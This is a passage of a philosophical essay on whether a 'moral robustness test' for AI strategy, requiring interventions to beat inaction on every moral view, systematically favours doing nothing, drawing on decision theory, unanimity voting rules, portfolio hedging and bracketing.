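# Do demands for morally robust AI strategy favour doing nothing?

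## What a moral robustness test asks of an AI strategy

Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect it to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Some of them respond by funding research on keeping AI systems under control, drafting laws, advising companies or campaigning for a slowdown. Each of these is an intervention, something an actor could do to change how AI develops, and AI strategy consists largely of choosing among them. The choice depends partly on facts about the technology. It also depends on ethics, because a plan that looks excellent on one moral view (a theory or outlook that ranks options) can look harmful on another, and thoughtful people hold different moral views or aren't sure which to hold.

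One response is to apply a moral robustness test, which requires an intervention to do well on every moral view one takes seriously. The test needs a baseline, which is the option or situation one compares the intervention with. The baseline is often inaction, meaning that the actor does not intervene while companies and countries keep competing to build more capable AI. An intervention has a positive sign on a moral view if it is better than the baseline on that view, and a negative sign if it is worse.

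### How an intervention changes sign

Much AI safety work aims to prevent human extinction. On a total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, the benefit of that work is roughly the product of how much it reduces the probability of extinction, the number of people who would otherwise never live, and their average welfare. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, quotes a calculation of this benefit by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10^14 lives are still to come, which they treat as a restricted estimate, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. On their main estimate of 10^24 lives, the same cut is worth as much as saving ten quadrillion lives.

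The sign of the result depends entirely on the third number, average welfare. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that lives will have significantly positive welfare on average. If average welfare were negative, the same multiplication would give an astronomical harm. The preprint also covers the case of someone who knows nothing about what life will be like thousands or millions of years from now and therefore gives good and bad futures equal odds. For that person, the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and the remaining reason to prevent extinction is roughly to save the people the extinction event would kill.

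People can also agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is good or bad overall. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (updated 2021) gives the example of a vast population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. If each happy life scores +1 and each miserable life scores −1, every hundred lives add up to +98. If each miserable life scores −100 instead, they add up to −1, and it would have been better for this civilisation never to exist. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Gloor guesses that a view starts to work that way in practice when it counts extreme suffering something like 100 or 1,000 times as much as the best happiness.

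Extinction-risk reduction looks quite different on such a view. Gloor argues that if humanity survives, it or its machines may colonise space, which could cause suffering on a scale impossible on Earth alone (the literature calls this an s-risk). The observable universe seems to be empty, so there is probably little suffering elsewhere for humanity to relieve. Gloor estimates that a biological or nuclear catastrophe would have an 80–93% chance of only delaying colonisation, so preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10–20% more likely. Avoiding a collapse would also help preserve stability and decent values, but he thinks, without much confidence, that these benefits are too small to compensate. He concludes that work against these risks is unpromising on downside-focused views and in some cases possibly harmful.

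A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might wipe out humanity and then colonise space, creating suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing its goals. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, could prevent that. Gloor therefore judges alignment research probably positive even on suffering-focused views, but thinks its effects could vary widely, because an AI with almost the right goals might produce more suffering than one with random goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

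A present-people view counts only the interests of people now alive, and here a slowdown can become the harmful option. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a simple comparison. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

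(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. Were the medical gain only 20 extra years, the same sum would put the limit at a third.

The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy in a model with two choices, now or never, and not a recommendation. Once Bostrom lets safety research lower the risk over time, waiting is often worthwhile, and a 3% annual discount on future years of life makes it worthwhile for longer. But the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. So on this view a short slowdown may be good and one of several decades bad. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

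Much also depends on whether "now alive" includes animals. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that if it does, and if animals' average welfare is negative, then the extinction of all life on Earth is positive even on views that ignore future generations.

A rights-based view judges an option partly by whether it violates anyone's rights, and on some versions no benefit makes up for a violation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives a useful example, though it is framed in terms of value rather than rights. Governments could form a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse at all times. If a future without catastrophe scores 100 and one with catastrophe scores 0, the plan gains 1 point from added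 safety and loses 5 from lower quality, so it does more harm than good even when judged by value alone. Someone who ranks options by rights might reject it however large the gain in safety.

*Moral uncertainty*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes doubt about morals, such as whether stealing is wrong, from doubt about facts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. A moral robustness test deals with doubt about morals. Consulting more moral views does not resolve doubts about how likely a catastrophe is or whether a slowdown would hold.

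### Three strengths of the test

"Comes out well on every view" is ambiguous. Write V_i(x) for the value of option x on moral view i, and b for the baseline of doing nothing. The requirement could then be any of these:

- Better than doing nothing on every view. Option x passes if V_i(x) > V_i(b) for every i. A single dissenting view sinks the intervention, however mild the dissent.
- Seriously objectionable on none. Option x may be somewhat worse than doing nothing on some views, so long as V_i(x) ≥ V_i(b) − t_i for every i, where t_i is the loss at which a serious objection begins on view i.
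- Not worse than some other option on every view. Option x fails only if there is a single alternative y with V_i(y) > V_i(x) for every i. Doing nothing enters as one option among the rest.

Without further qualification, "moral robustness test" means the strict version, better than doing nothing on every view.

Suppose that some piece of alignment research is better than doing nothing on the total, suffering-focused and present-people views, while a long slowdown is better than doing nothing on the first two views but worse on the third. Under the strict version of the test, the research passes and the slowdown fails. If a strategy fails only when it is seriously objectionable on some view, whether the slowdown passes depends on how much people now alive would lose. That loss could be large, since Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day and a successful superintelligence might prevent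 some of them. Under the purely comparative version, the slowdown passes unless a single other option is better on all three views. Doing nothing fails this version because the research is better on all three.

The versions are only roughly ordered by strength. A small grant may be better than doing nothing on every view, but worse on every view than a larger grant for the same work. It would then pass the strict version and fail the comparative one.

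Of the three versions, only the comparative one needs no fixed zero point, and much of the literature uses one. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the baseline is an action that wastes the time or money under one's control, and an action's impact is its gain in expected value over that baseline. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have discussed the strict version since at least 2020, using the term "robustly positive" for actions that pass it. A 2020 proposal for hedging against moral uncertainty assigns doing nothing (spending the money on oneself, say) a value of zero for each affected group, and counts a mix of projects as a success if its expected effect on every group is above zero. The proposal presents this as a preference, not a requirement of rationality.

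Gloor's standard is looser. He thinks it is sometimes acceptable, or even rationally required, to do something that is bad according to a plausible moral view if the benefit according to other views is large enough. He wants it to be rare for one side to be harmed when the other gains little from it.

### Why people want such a test

The most obvious motive for the test is humility. Much of the disagreement between total and suffering-focused views depends on population ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with the value of creating new lives, which remains deeply contested. One could give each moral view a probability and add up the results, but that requires an exchange rate between, say, a rights violation and a quantity of happiness. The *Moral uncertainty* entry lists the apparent lack of any principled rate as one of the field's two main problems. Different ways of combining moral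 views can also lead to quite different priorities, as Davis stresses in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*. All three versions of the test avoid the exchange rate because they compare options only within one view at a time. They don't settle which views to include, and on the strict version, adding a view can shrink the set of interventions that pass but never enlarge it.

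Cooperation is a reason to seek morally robust strategies even for people who have no doubts about their own ethics. Someone certain of a suffering-focused view still shares the world, and often a funding pool, with people who want humanity to survive and flourish. Gloor recommends giving more weight to interventions that are good by other people's values and less to those that are bad by them. The adjustment should be larger the more people hold those values, or the more likely those people are to become allies. He says that people who share his downside-focused views should therefore not increase extinction risk, and should look for ways to reduce suffering in a manner others can welcome.

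The case for cooperation is stronger if the people closest to the technology have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemical guest commentary, claims that employees of AI companies are far from representative of the public and that a large fraction of those involved in AI development lean utilitarian. If so, an intervention that looks good to them may well look bad to many of the people it affects, and testing it against a range of moral views would give those people something like a veto.

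Some people who work on AI risk also fear that their work will backfire. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a veteran of the field, who puts the odds that his own work does good at above even but worse than 51 to 49. He says he has to live with the possibility that his overall impact will be negative. The same post reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

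A moral robustness test addresses only part of this fear. It can detect an intervention that does what its backers intend but is bad on a moral view they neglected, but not one that fails because they misjudged the world. Karnofsky's worry seems to be at least as much about that second kind of failure. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the factual problem is enough by itself to prevent an impartial altruist from ranking strategies by their consequences, because there are many relevant futures nobody has conceived of.

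Gloor is fairly hopeful that some interventions would pass on both total and suffering-focused views, including AI strategy, AI safety work that takes care to avoid the worst failures, and international cooperation. He also expects the rule "buy more time to think" to serve both views, but a present-people view can count against advice like this if the delay is long. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls s-risk reduction an "especially robust" cause, on the grounds that preventing intense suffering is a high priority on a wide variety of moral views. Gloor concedes, though, that it is hard to find interventions that are both robustly positive and highly impactful even on downside-focused views alone, and adding more views under the strict version makes it harder still.

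An actor who applies the strict version may therefore reject many interventions, each because of a single moral view. Doing nothing is never rejected, because it is the baseline and so scores zero on every view. If every intervention fails the test, doing nothing is the only option left.

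## The charge: requiring agreement among moral views favours inaction

Critics of the strict test object to that last step. In an AI race, one actor's inaction can have consequences as large as those of any intervention, yet an actor who applies the test never has to justify the consequences of doing nothing.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. An intervention passes only if it is better than the baseline on every moral view the actor takes seriously.
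2. The baseline is inaction.
3. Inaction has nothing to pass. Compared with itself it scores zero on every view, however bad its consequences are on some of them.
4. Serious moral views disagree so much that most interventions large enough to matter are worse than inaction on at least one of them.
5. When no intervention passes, the actor does nothing.
6. So the actor will often do nothing, even when several moral views rank doing nothing far below the interventions she has turned down.
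7. She did not get the baseline, or its exemption from the test, from any of the moral views she consulted. The preference for inaction therefore comes from the way she built the test, and she owes a separate reason for it.

A defender can dispute premise 4. Gloor expects AI strategy work and international cooperation to look good on both total and suffering-focused views. If the charge were that no strategy ever passes, one such example would refute it. The defender can also dispute premise 5, because an actor who finds that nothing passes could conclude that the test gives her no guidance and choose in some other way. But the test is no longer a requirement if an intervention that fails it may still go ahead.

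In its strongest form, the charge is that an actor's conclusion can change with her choice of baseline, even when every moral view, probability and fact stays the same. This charge can hold even if some interventions pass the test. It should trouble someone who adopted the test to be fair to all moral views. She can either put inaction through the test too or give a moral reason for exempting it. Philosophers have offered such reasons, including the distinction between doing and allowing harm and the precautionary principle, and the charge does not show that they fail. Nor does the charge assume that the actor is psychologically biased, since an unbiased actor who applied the same test would get the same result.

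### One set of numbers, three conclusions

Suppose an actor has three options and takes three moral views seriously. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each option relative to doing nothing.

| Option | Total view | Suffering-focused view | Present-people view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | −2 | 3 |
| Slowdown | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Research that gives an AI almost the right goals might increase suffering, and a long slowdown in AI development might deprive people alive today of the medical benefits of superintelligence.

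Research fails the strict test because of its −2, and the slowdown because of its −1. That leaves doing nothing, even though it is not the best option on any of the three views. It comes last on the total view and second on the other two.

An actor might instead use the slowdown as the baseline if governments had already agreed to one and the question was whether to give it up. Subtracting the slowdown's values from each row gives research (2, −3, 4) and doing nothing (−8, −1, 1). Both have a negative number, so both fail and only the slowdown remains. With research as the baseline, the slowdown scores (−2, 3, −4) and doing nothing scores (−10, 2, −3), so only research remains.

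Subtracting the same row from every option can't change how any moral view ranks them. The conclusion changes because no option here is better than another on all three views. Without a weighting of the views to decide between them, the options are incomparable. When every pair of options is incomparable, the strict test always selects the option the actor started with.

Adding up the scores would avoid the problem. With equal weights, research gets 11, the slowdown 8 and doing nothing 0. Measured from the slowdown, the totals become 3, 0 and −8, and the order is the same. But adding requires the exchange rate between moral views that people adopt the test to avoid. The purely comparative version of the test keeps all three options whatever the baseline, since none is worse than another on every view, but then the actor still has to choose among them. (The table also leaves out mixtures of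 research and slowdown, some of which may pass where each fails alone.)

The chance of passing the strict test can fall quickly as the number of moral views grows. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that an intervention has a 0.8 chance of being better than inaction on any given view. If the chances are independent, the probability that it passes is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, with five views and 0.8^10, or about 0.11, with ten.

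The chances are seldom independent. Views with similar foundations tend to agree, and if all ten always agreed, the probability of passing would stay at 0.8. Views can also conflict systematically. If each of five views counts against a different fifth of the candidate interventions, none passes, although each view favours 80% of them. Inaction passes however many views there are and however they relate to one another.

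A new view can also never count against inaction. Suppose a fourth view holds that inaction is a moral disaster. Because scores are relative to inaction, this view can only give the two interventions very high scores, say +1,000 each. Under the strict test, +1,000 counts for no more than +1, so the mild objections already in the table still block both interventions.

### Inertia in decision theory

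Economists have studied a rule with the same structure, though for uncertainty about facts and not about morals. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, described people who can't settle on one probability for an uncertain event. He dropped the standard assumption that a person can rank any two gambles. The person in his model has a whole set Π of probability distributions, and prefers gamble x to gamble y only if

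E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where E_π is the expected value under distribution π. If one puts moral views in place of the distributions, this is the condition "better on every view".

Many pairs of gambles will then be incomparable, so the model needs a rule for how the person chooses between them. Bewley added an inertia assumption, under which the person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers. One of his examples is an investor who finds a new opportunity hard to evaluate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the investment gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails, and the investor thinks the chance of success is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Its expected value is then between −20 and 40, so she declines. She also declines the opposite side of the bet, which has an expected value between −40 and 20.

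Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption. He argues that it is consistent with rationality, but writes that it "is not a consequence of rationality". Someone who chose an option incomparable with the status quo would be just as rational. The set of distributions alone does not favour the status quo, and neither does a set of moral views. In the table above, the views leave research, the slowdown and doing nothing incomparable. The rule "if nothing passes, do nothing" is a further assumption that needs its own defence.

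Bewley defends inertia on the grounds that it protects people from a series of switches that leaves them worse off. Suppose a funder supports the research in the table, worth (10, −2, 3), and is willing to switch to any incomparable option. She might switch to the slowdown at (8, 1, −1), and then to a badly run version of the research at (9, −3, 2). Each switch is between incomparable options, but she ends up with something worse on all three views than what she started with. With inertia, she would have refused the first switch.

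This is a good reason to keep to the current plan, but for the funder here that means continuing to fund research. In Bewley's informal statement of the idea, someone who rejects a new alternative carries on with their previous plans. An organisation that has campaigned for a slowdown for years would therefore keep campaigning. Bewley's kind of inertia leads to doing nothing only when an actor was already planning to do nothing, so it can't support a test that uses inaction as everyone's baseline.

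### The unanimity rule and its critics

Hill (2018) points out that incomplete preferences also arise naturally in groups. Political theorists were arguing about the group version well before Bewley. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) considered which voting rule a person would want if she didn't know which side of future votes she would be on. Under majority rule, she may end up in the minority and bear losses without compensation. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent brings those expected losses to zero. They concluded that a rational individual would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

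They thought payments could make such agreement possible, and gave the example of a factory whose smoke damages nearby homes. If the damage is real, everyone could agree to tax the owners of the damaged property and compensate the factory's owners for the cost of equipment to reduce the smoke. The residents pay to be rid of the smoke because it continues if talks fail. Had clean air been the starting point, the factory would have needed the residents' consent and would presumably have had to pay them.

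Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, concluded that the ideal of government by universal consent is logically unattainable. He emphasises that private harm can continue while government policy stays the same. He quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action is. People who wanted the government to act have not consented to its inaction, so a rule that blocks every contested action still imposes inaction on them.

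Rae cites an earlier criticism in Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965). He also cites Alexander Hamilton, who warned in the *Federalist* that when a minority can block decisions, a foreign ally could use bribes to stop a country from making peace, so that the rule protects a status quo of war.

In one of Barry's examples, five people in a train compartment decide by majority vote whether to allow smoking. A unanimity rule would not settle the matter until someone said what happens when the passengers disagree. If smoking is allowed unless all five accept a ban, one smoker can decide for everyone, and if it is allowed only when all five agree, one non-smoker can do the same.

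Supporters of unanimity have chosen different defaults. Rae notes that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell required unanimity both to increase public spending and to sustain it. A single objector could therefore end an existing programme under Wicksell's rule, but could save it under a rule that requires unanimous consent for any change.

Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, defend Buchanan but take the criticism seriously. They separate two complaints that critics often conflate. The first is that the rule treats alternatives unequally, because the status quo needs fewer supporters than any alternative. Suppose five voters decide by a two-thirds rule, and three prefer a reform while two prefer the status quo. The status quo stays, and it would also stay if all five voters reversed their preferences. The second complaint is that the rule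 treats people unequally, by giving those who like the status quo more power than those who don't.

Both complaints also apply to the strict robustness test. An intervention needs the support of every moral view, while inaction needs the support of only one, so any view that favours inaction has a veto that the others lack.

In Buchanan's defence, Munger and Vanberg argue that critics of the status quo's privilege need their own standard for judging the status quo and any changes to it. Buchanan doubted that anyone could supply a standard of legitimacy independent of agreement. This reply has some force in the moral case, where the obvious standard would be an exchange rate between moral views, which nobody has found. But without a standard, the actor can't say that inaction is better overall than an intervention, any more than she can say the reverse.

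Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend unanimity for all collective decisions. Reaching agreement takes time and resources, and the amount needed rises rapidly with the number of people who must agree. A rational person will therefore accept less than unanimity for some decisions, even though some will go against her. An actor who applied this reasoning to moral views would let some interventions go ahead despite objections from one or two views, if complete agreement would take too much time or too many resources. Her test would be closer to the version in which only serious objections block an intervention.

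### "No law" as the default

The philosopher Gerald Gaus accepted that a unanimity requirement can favour one political position, and he defended that result. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) starts from the principle that the state must be able to justify its coercive laws to every member of the public. A law is eligible only if every member believes its benefits outweigh its costs, compared with having no law on the matter. Gaus concludes that this allows a wide range of liberal systems, including egalitarian ones, but overall "tilts" towards classical liberalism and so towards limited government.

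In one of his examples, Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris consider laws A, B, C and D. Betty and Doris think C is worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D. All four prefer both A and B to no law, so those two are eligible, and a reasonable procedure such as a democratic vote can choose between them. A requirement of this kind therefore need not lead to paralysis. Whether it does depends on how much people disagree about which options are better than nothing, and on what counts as "nothing".

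The political theorist Andrew Lister objected in *Public justification and the limits of state action* (2010) that the non-coercive default, or what counts as doing "nothing", can be specified in different ways. In *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (2011), he shows how much the outcome depends on the specification. Suppose everyone prefers having property rights to having none, but some people reasonably object to taxing the rich to help the poor. If the public decides the two questions separately, property rights pass and redistribution fails. If it instead treats them as one question with three options (property rights with redistribution, property rights without it, or neither), everyone prefers either of the first two to the third. Both are then eligible, and a majority may choose redistribution, even though nobody's views have changed.

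Lister calls this the "zoom" problem, and he doesn't think always zooming out would solve it. State support for high culture would also pass if the only alternative were a world without property rights.

The same thing can happen in AI strategy. Suppose that better security at AI companies is worth (4, 4, 4) on the three views in the table, another invented figure, and that values add. The slowdown fails on its own, but packaged with security it scores (12, 5, 3) and passes easily. If an actor takes better security for granted and asks only whether to add the slowdown, the score is again (8, 1, −1) and the slowdown fails. So an actor has to decide both how to divide up her options and what to compare them with, and her moral views may not settle either question.

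The agreement requirement could apply to each additional bit of coercion separately. Libertarians have a reason to like this version, since it stops a contested policy from passing as part of a popular package. Lister points out that the more finely coercion is measured, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator. Gaus rejects this version, arguing that it confuses showing that a law is better than no law with showing that it is the best one.

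*Gaus on Coercion and Welfare-State Capitalism*, a critique, nevertheless finds an argument about increments of coercion in Gaus's later work. The critique denies that redistribution need involve more coercion. Suppose one person owns a town house and a country house, and another person is homeless. A state that transfers the town house threatens the owner with punishment if he refuses to give it up, and threatens the homeless person if he tries to take the country house. A state that transfers nothing threatens the homeless person if he tries to take either house, so each scheme involves two threats. People overlook the threats in the second scheme because they think of existing property as natural, when it is the product of a social choice.

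Gaus does have a moral reason for his default. He thinks people who limit others' liberty owe them a justification, while people who leave others alone do not, and he accepts that this presumption itself needs an argument. An AI strategist could apply this presumption to a slowdown that governments enforce by law, but it would be of little use against a grant for alignment research, which coerces nobody in any ordinary sense. A test that measures both the grant and the enforced slowdown against inaction therefore needs a different justification.

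Lister would apply the unanimity requirement to reasons, not laws. People would set aside any reason that some of them reasonably reject, but disagreement about a law would no longer block it. An actor with several moral views could similarly set aside considerations that matter under only one of them and act on the rest. Inaction would then have no special status. However, the actor would have to decide which considerations the views share, and might ignore something very important under one of them.

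### Saving money for later

The tilt toward inaction can also look like prudence. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the indirect effects of our actions matter so much, and are so hard to foresee, that they undermine many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. His examples include efforts to reduce extinction risk by raising awareness of AI's dangers. He sees no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and no prospect of getting any.

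In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, one reader replied that not every way of helping the future is subject to such radical uncertainty, since an altruist can save money and spend it when better evidence arrives. Another comment called saving a very robust strategy, though perhaps not the best one.

Another participant questioned that assumption. Saving gives more power to whoever controls the money later. Those people may make bad decisions, which would have larger effects because they have more to spend. A growing fund could also attract groups with the military or political power to seize it. People may know more in the future, but that doesn't necessarily make a large mistake less likely.

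This exchange was about facts, but saving also faces moral disagreement. On a suffering-focused view, it may be harmful to build up a fund whose future trustees will spend it on spreading life through space. On a present-people view, money that stays invested until everyone now alive has died helps none of them. Saving could easily be worse, on at least one moral view, than never having had the money to give. It would then fail the strict test, as research and the slowdown do in the table.

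Saving may still be wise, because many moral views give some weight to keeping options open and good opportunities to reduce the risks from AI may well appear later. But this case for saving depends on what the money will do and who will control it. A funder who withholds a research grant until it is clear, on every moral view, whether the grant would do good or harm should require the same clarity about saving.

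## The reply that a robustness test only compares options

Defenders of moral robustness can accept this arithmetic and still deny that they favour inaction. Their best reply is that the problem comes from the baseline, and that a sound test doesn't have one. The actor instead compares her options two at a time, treating doing nothing like any other option.

In the running example, where research is worth (10, −2, 3) and the slowdown (8, 1, −1) relative to doing nothing, every pair of options is incomparable. This doesn't mean that doing nothing is better than research, or that the two are equally good. If they were equally good, even the smallest improvement to research would make it the better option. But adding 0.1 to research on every view gives (10.1, −1.9, 3.1), which is still incomparable with doing nothing.

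She still needs a rule for what she may do when so many options are incomparable. The usual proposal is maximality, on which an option is permissible unless some other available option is better. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, state it for a menu of options A as

C(A) = {a in A : no b in A is better than a}.

They use the rule for uncertainty about facts and compare options across a set of probability distributions, much as Bewley did. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds the rule plausible for cases of deep uncertainty but calls it permissive. Kollin and colleagues defend this permissiveness. A stricter rule would forbid some options even when nothing better was available, and they see no reason for a consequentialist, who judges options by their consequences alone, to forbid those options.

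The purely comparative version of the test is essentially maximality, with moral views in place of probability distributions, and it keeps all three options. Inaction is no longer exempt from the test, and if the actor does nothing, she can't give the test as her reason, because it also permits funding research.

Critics reply that an actor who may do any of three things still has to end up doing one of them, and if she never decides, she does nothing. A grant committee that can't choose between two proposals, for example, funds neither. To fund research, the actor has to choose it from a set of incomparable options, and the robustness test gives her no reason to.

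This is a good prediction about undecided people but a weaker objection to the rule. An undecided actor could roll a die, and would then intervene two times out of three. The rejoinder does establish that permissibility is a low bar. The critics complained that an actor might do nothing even when several views rank inaction far below the alternatives, and maximality allows this.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a somewhat stricter rule for uncertainty about probabilities, which permits only options that are best on at least one of the distributions. Applied to moral views, the rule excludes inaction in the example, because research is best on two views and the slowdown is best on the third. But it would also exclude a compromise worth (9, 0.9, 2.9), which is nearly the best option on all three views but isn't the best on any.

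### Splitting the budget

There is a way to rule out inaction without going beyond maximality. In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, the 2020 proposal that the first section mentioned, Michael St. Jules argues that people should apply such tests to portfolios of interventions and not to each intervention separately. Suppose the actor puts 30% of her budget into research and 70% into the slowdown, and that effects add up in proportion to spending. The mixture is then worth

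0.3 × (10, −2, 3) + 0.7 × (8, 1, −1) = (8.6, 0.1, 0.2).

Although neither part is better than doing nothing on every view, the combination is, so doing nothing is impermissible under maximality. St. Jules points out that this result doesn't depend on setting the value of inaction to zero.

Once she can split her money, the pairwise test also forbids any plan that leaves part of the budget unspent, because she could spend that part on the 30/70 mixture and do better on all three views. It permits every way of spending the whole budget on the two interventions, from all research to all slowdown.

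This works because no weighting of the three views makes inaction the best option, so she can reject it without knowing the right weights. If she gives the suffering-focused view more weight than the present-people view, the slowdown beats doing nothing, and otherwise research does.

St. Jules develops the idea with three charitable interventions, aimed at people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. Each could plausibly do more harm than good overall, for instance because people who escape poverty may eat more meat. Splitting a budget among them in the ratio 1:4:5 comes out better for all three groups than doing nothing. His example needs all three interventions, because any two could leave some group worse off.

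He thinks rationality requires a consequentialist to avoid any portfolio that another one beats. He also personally prefers portfolios that pass the strict test, which is much more demanding. In the running example, research has to get more than a quarter of the money so that people now alive don't lose out, and less than a third so that suffering doesn't increase.

It is also hard to see why the actor should prefer a mixture inside that range to spending everything on research. The two are incomparable, and research alone scores higher on both the total view (10 against 8.6) and the present-people view (3 against 0.2). What passes the strict test also still depends on the baseline. If a slowdown were already in place, moving money to research or leaving it idle would be worse on the suffering-focused view, so only the slowdown itself would pass.

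The mixture could fail for several reasons. If research scored −3 on the suffering-focused view instead of −2, no split would be better than doing nothing on all three views. The assumption of proportional effects is also doubtful. Thirty per cent of a research budget probably buys about 30% of the research, but 70% of a campaign for a slowdown may produce no slowdown at all if the campaign must first persuade a legislature or a second country. (The parts may also help each other, since a slowdown gives researchers more time.) And St. Jules notes that on some ethical theories nothing compensates for breaking a moral rule. If an enforced slowdown violates rights on such a theory, every portfolio that includes it fails.

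The answer also depends on whose portfolio is tested. If the AI risk community as a whole should do better than doing nothing on every view, and it has spent nearly all its money on research, a new donor should give everything to the slowdown. St. Jules doubts that anyone has a fundamental reason to choose as a member of a community, though he accepts that coordination is useful. He also says that people need not hedge at once, since they can deal with harmful side effects later or expect others to. An actor who relies on others for this can fund research alone with a fairly clear conscience, provided that they do deal with the side effects.

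A reader raised a harder problem in the comments on the proposal. If a portfolio's effects can be added up across components, and the portfolio beats the default on every component, then at least one of its interventions must beat the default in total. The 30/70 mixture adds up to 8.9, the weighted average of research at 11 and the slowdown at 8. Someone who can add up the effects would therefore do better to put everything into research. The same reader said that interventions should also be compared with one another, unless the default has a privileged status. St. Jules accepted the point about adding. He replied that portfolios matter when people are truly uncertain about ethics or can't justify a single scale, and that the moral robustness test is for people in that position.

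### Setting aside what one can't assess

Kollin and colleagues seek firmer guidance in another way. They start from Mogensen's example of a choice between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In their simple model, the child whom the nets save gains 10 and the child who gets a wish gains 1. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish. If she pays for nets, it lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, because saving lives might increase the population.

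The wish has an expected total value of 6, and the nets' expected total value lies between −60 and 15, so the two options are incomparable and maximality permits both. Yet most people would say she should buy the nets, and that her ignorance about the distant future shouldn't override a clear benefit to a child. Two forms of bracketing attempt to make this intuition precise.

In the bottom-up form, the donor considers the beneficiaries one at a time. She sets aside anyone for whom she can't tell which option is better, here future generations, and adds up the effects on the rest. The total favours the nets by 10 to 1.

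In the top-down form, she finds every group of beneficiaries for which all her probability distributions agree about which option has the higher total. She keeps only the groups that she can't enlarge without losing that agreement. An option wins if it is at least as good for all the groups she has kept and better for at least one. Here the only group left is the two children together, and the nets win again.

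The two forms can disagree. Suppose nobody has any idea how likely some event is. Option a gives Ann 1 whatever happens, and gives 10 to Bob if the event occurs and to Cat if it doesn't. Option b gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 to Cat if the event occurs and to Bob if it doesn't. The total is 11 under option a and 20 under option b, whether or not the event occurs. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Cat, so the bottom-up form counts only Ann and ranks a above b. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up form for this reason.

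The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends it in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*. Ann could object to option b on her own behalf, since she is certain to do worse under it. Given what anyone knows, neither Bob nor Cat has a matching objection to option a. Impartial Partially argues that if individual people are the source of our reasons to help, we should work out how each of them fares before adding anything up.

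Neither bottom-up nor top-down bracketing treats inaction specially, because both compare doing nothing with the other options. But the choice between them could matter a lot for a slowdown. Suppose slowing AI companies down would certainly harm a particular person, while its total benefits are certain but nobody can say who would receive them. Bottom-up bracketing then favours leaving the companies alone, and top-down bracketing favours the slowdown. If instead the slowdown had the identifiable beneficiary, and the benefits of inaction were certain only in total, bottom-up bracketing would favour the slowdown.

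Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to favour work whose benefits arrive soon. People are generally more clueless about the far future than about the next few years, so bracketing usually excludes far-future effects. An actor who uses it may well buy bed nets instead of funding AI safety, which puts her money to use but keeps her out of the AI race.

That conclusion depends on how little anyone can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because such efforts can backfire in ways nobody has thought of. An AI catastrophe might also come soon enough to kill the children who sleep under the nets, so an actor can't set AI risk aside merely by setting aside the far future. She could do so only if she couldn't tell whether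 her intervention raises or lowers the risk to people already alive.

### Setting aside undecided moral views

Kollin and colleagues apply bracketing to beneficiaries. DiGiovanni, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025), applies the same method to normative views, by which he means a moral theory combined with principles about what to believe and how to decide. He wanted to solve a problem with averaging over such views. If a heavily weighted view leaves an option's value largely undetermined, the average is largely undetermined too. Someone who puts most of her weight on a view like that couldn't even conclude that kicking a puppy is wrong, since the kick might affect human survival through some far-fetched chain of events.

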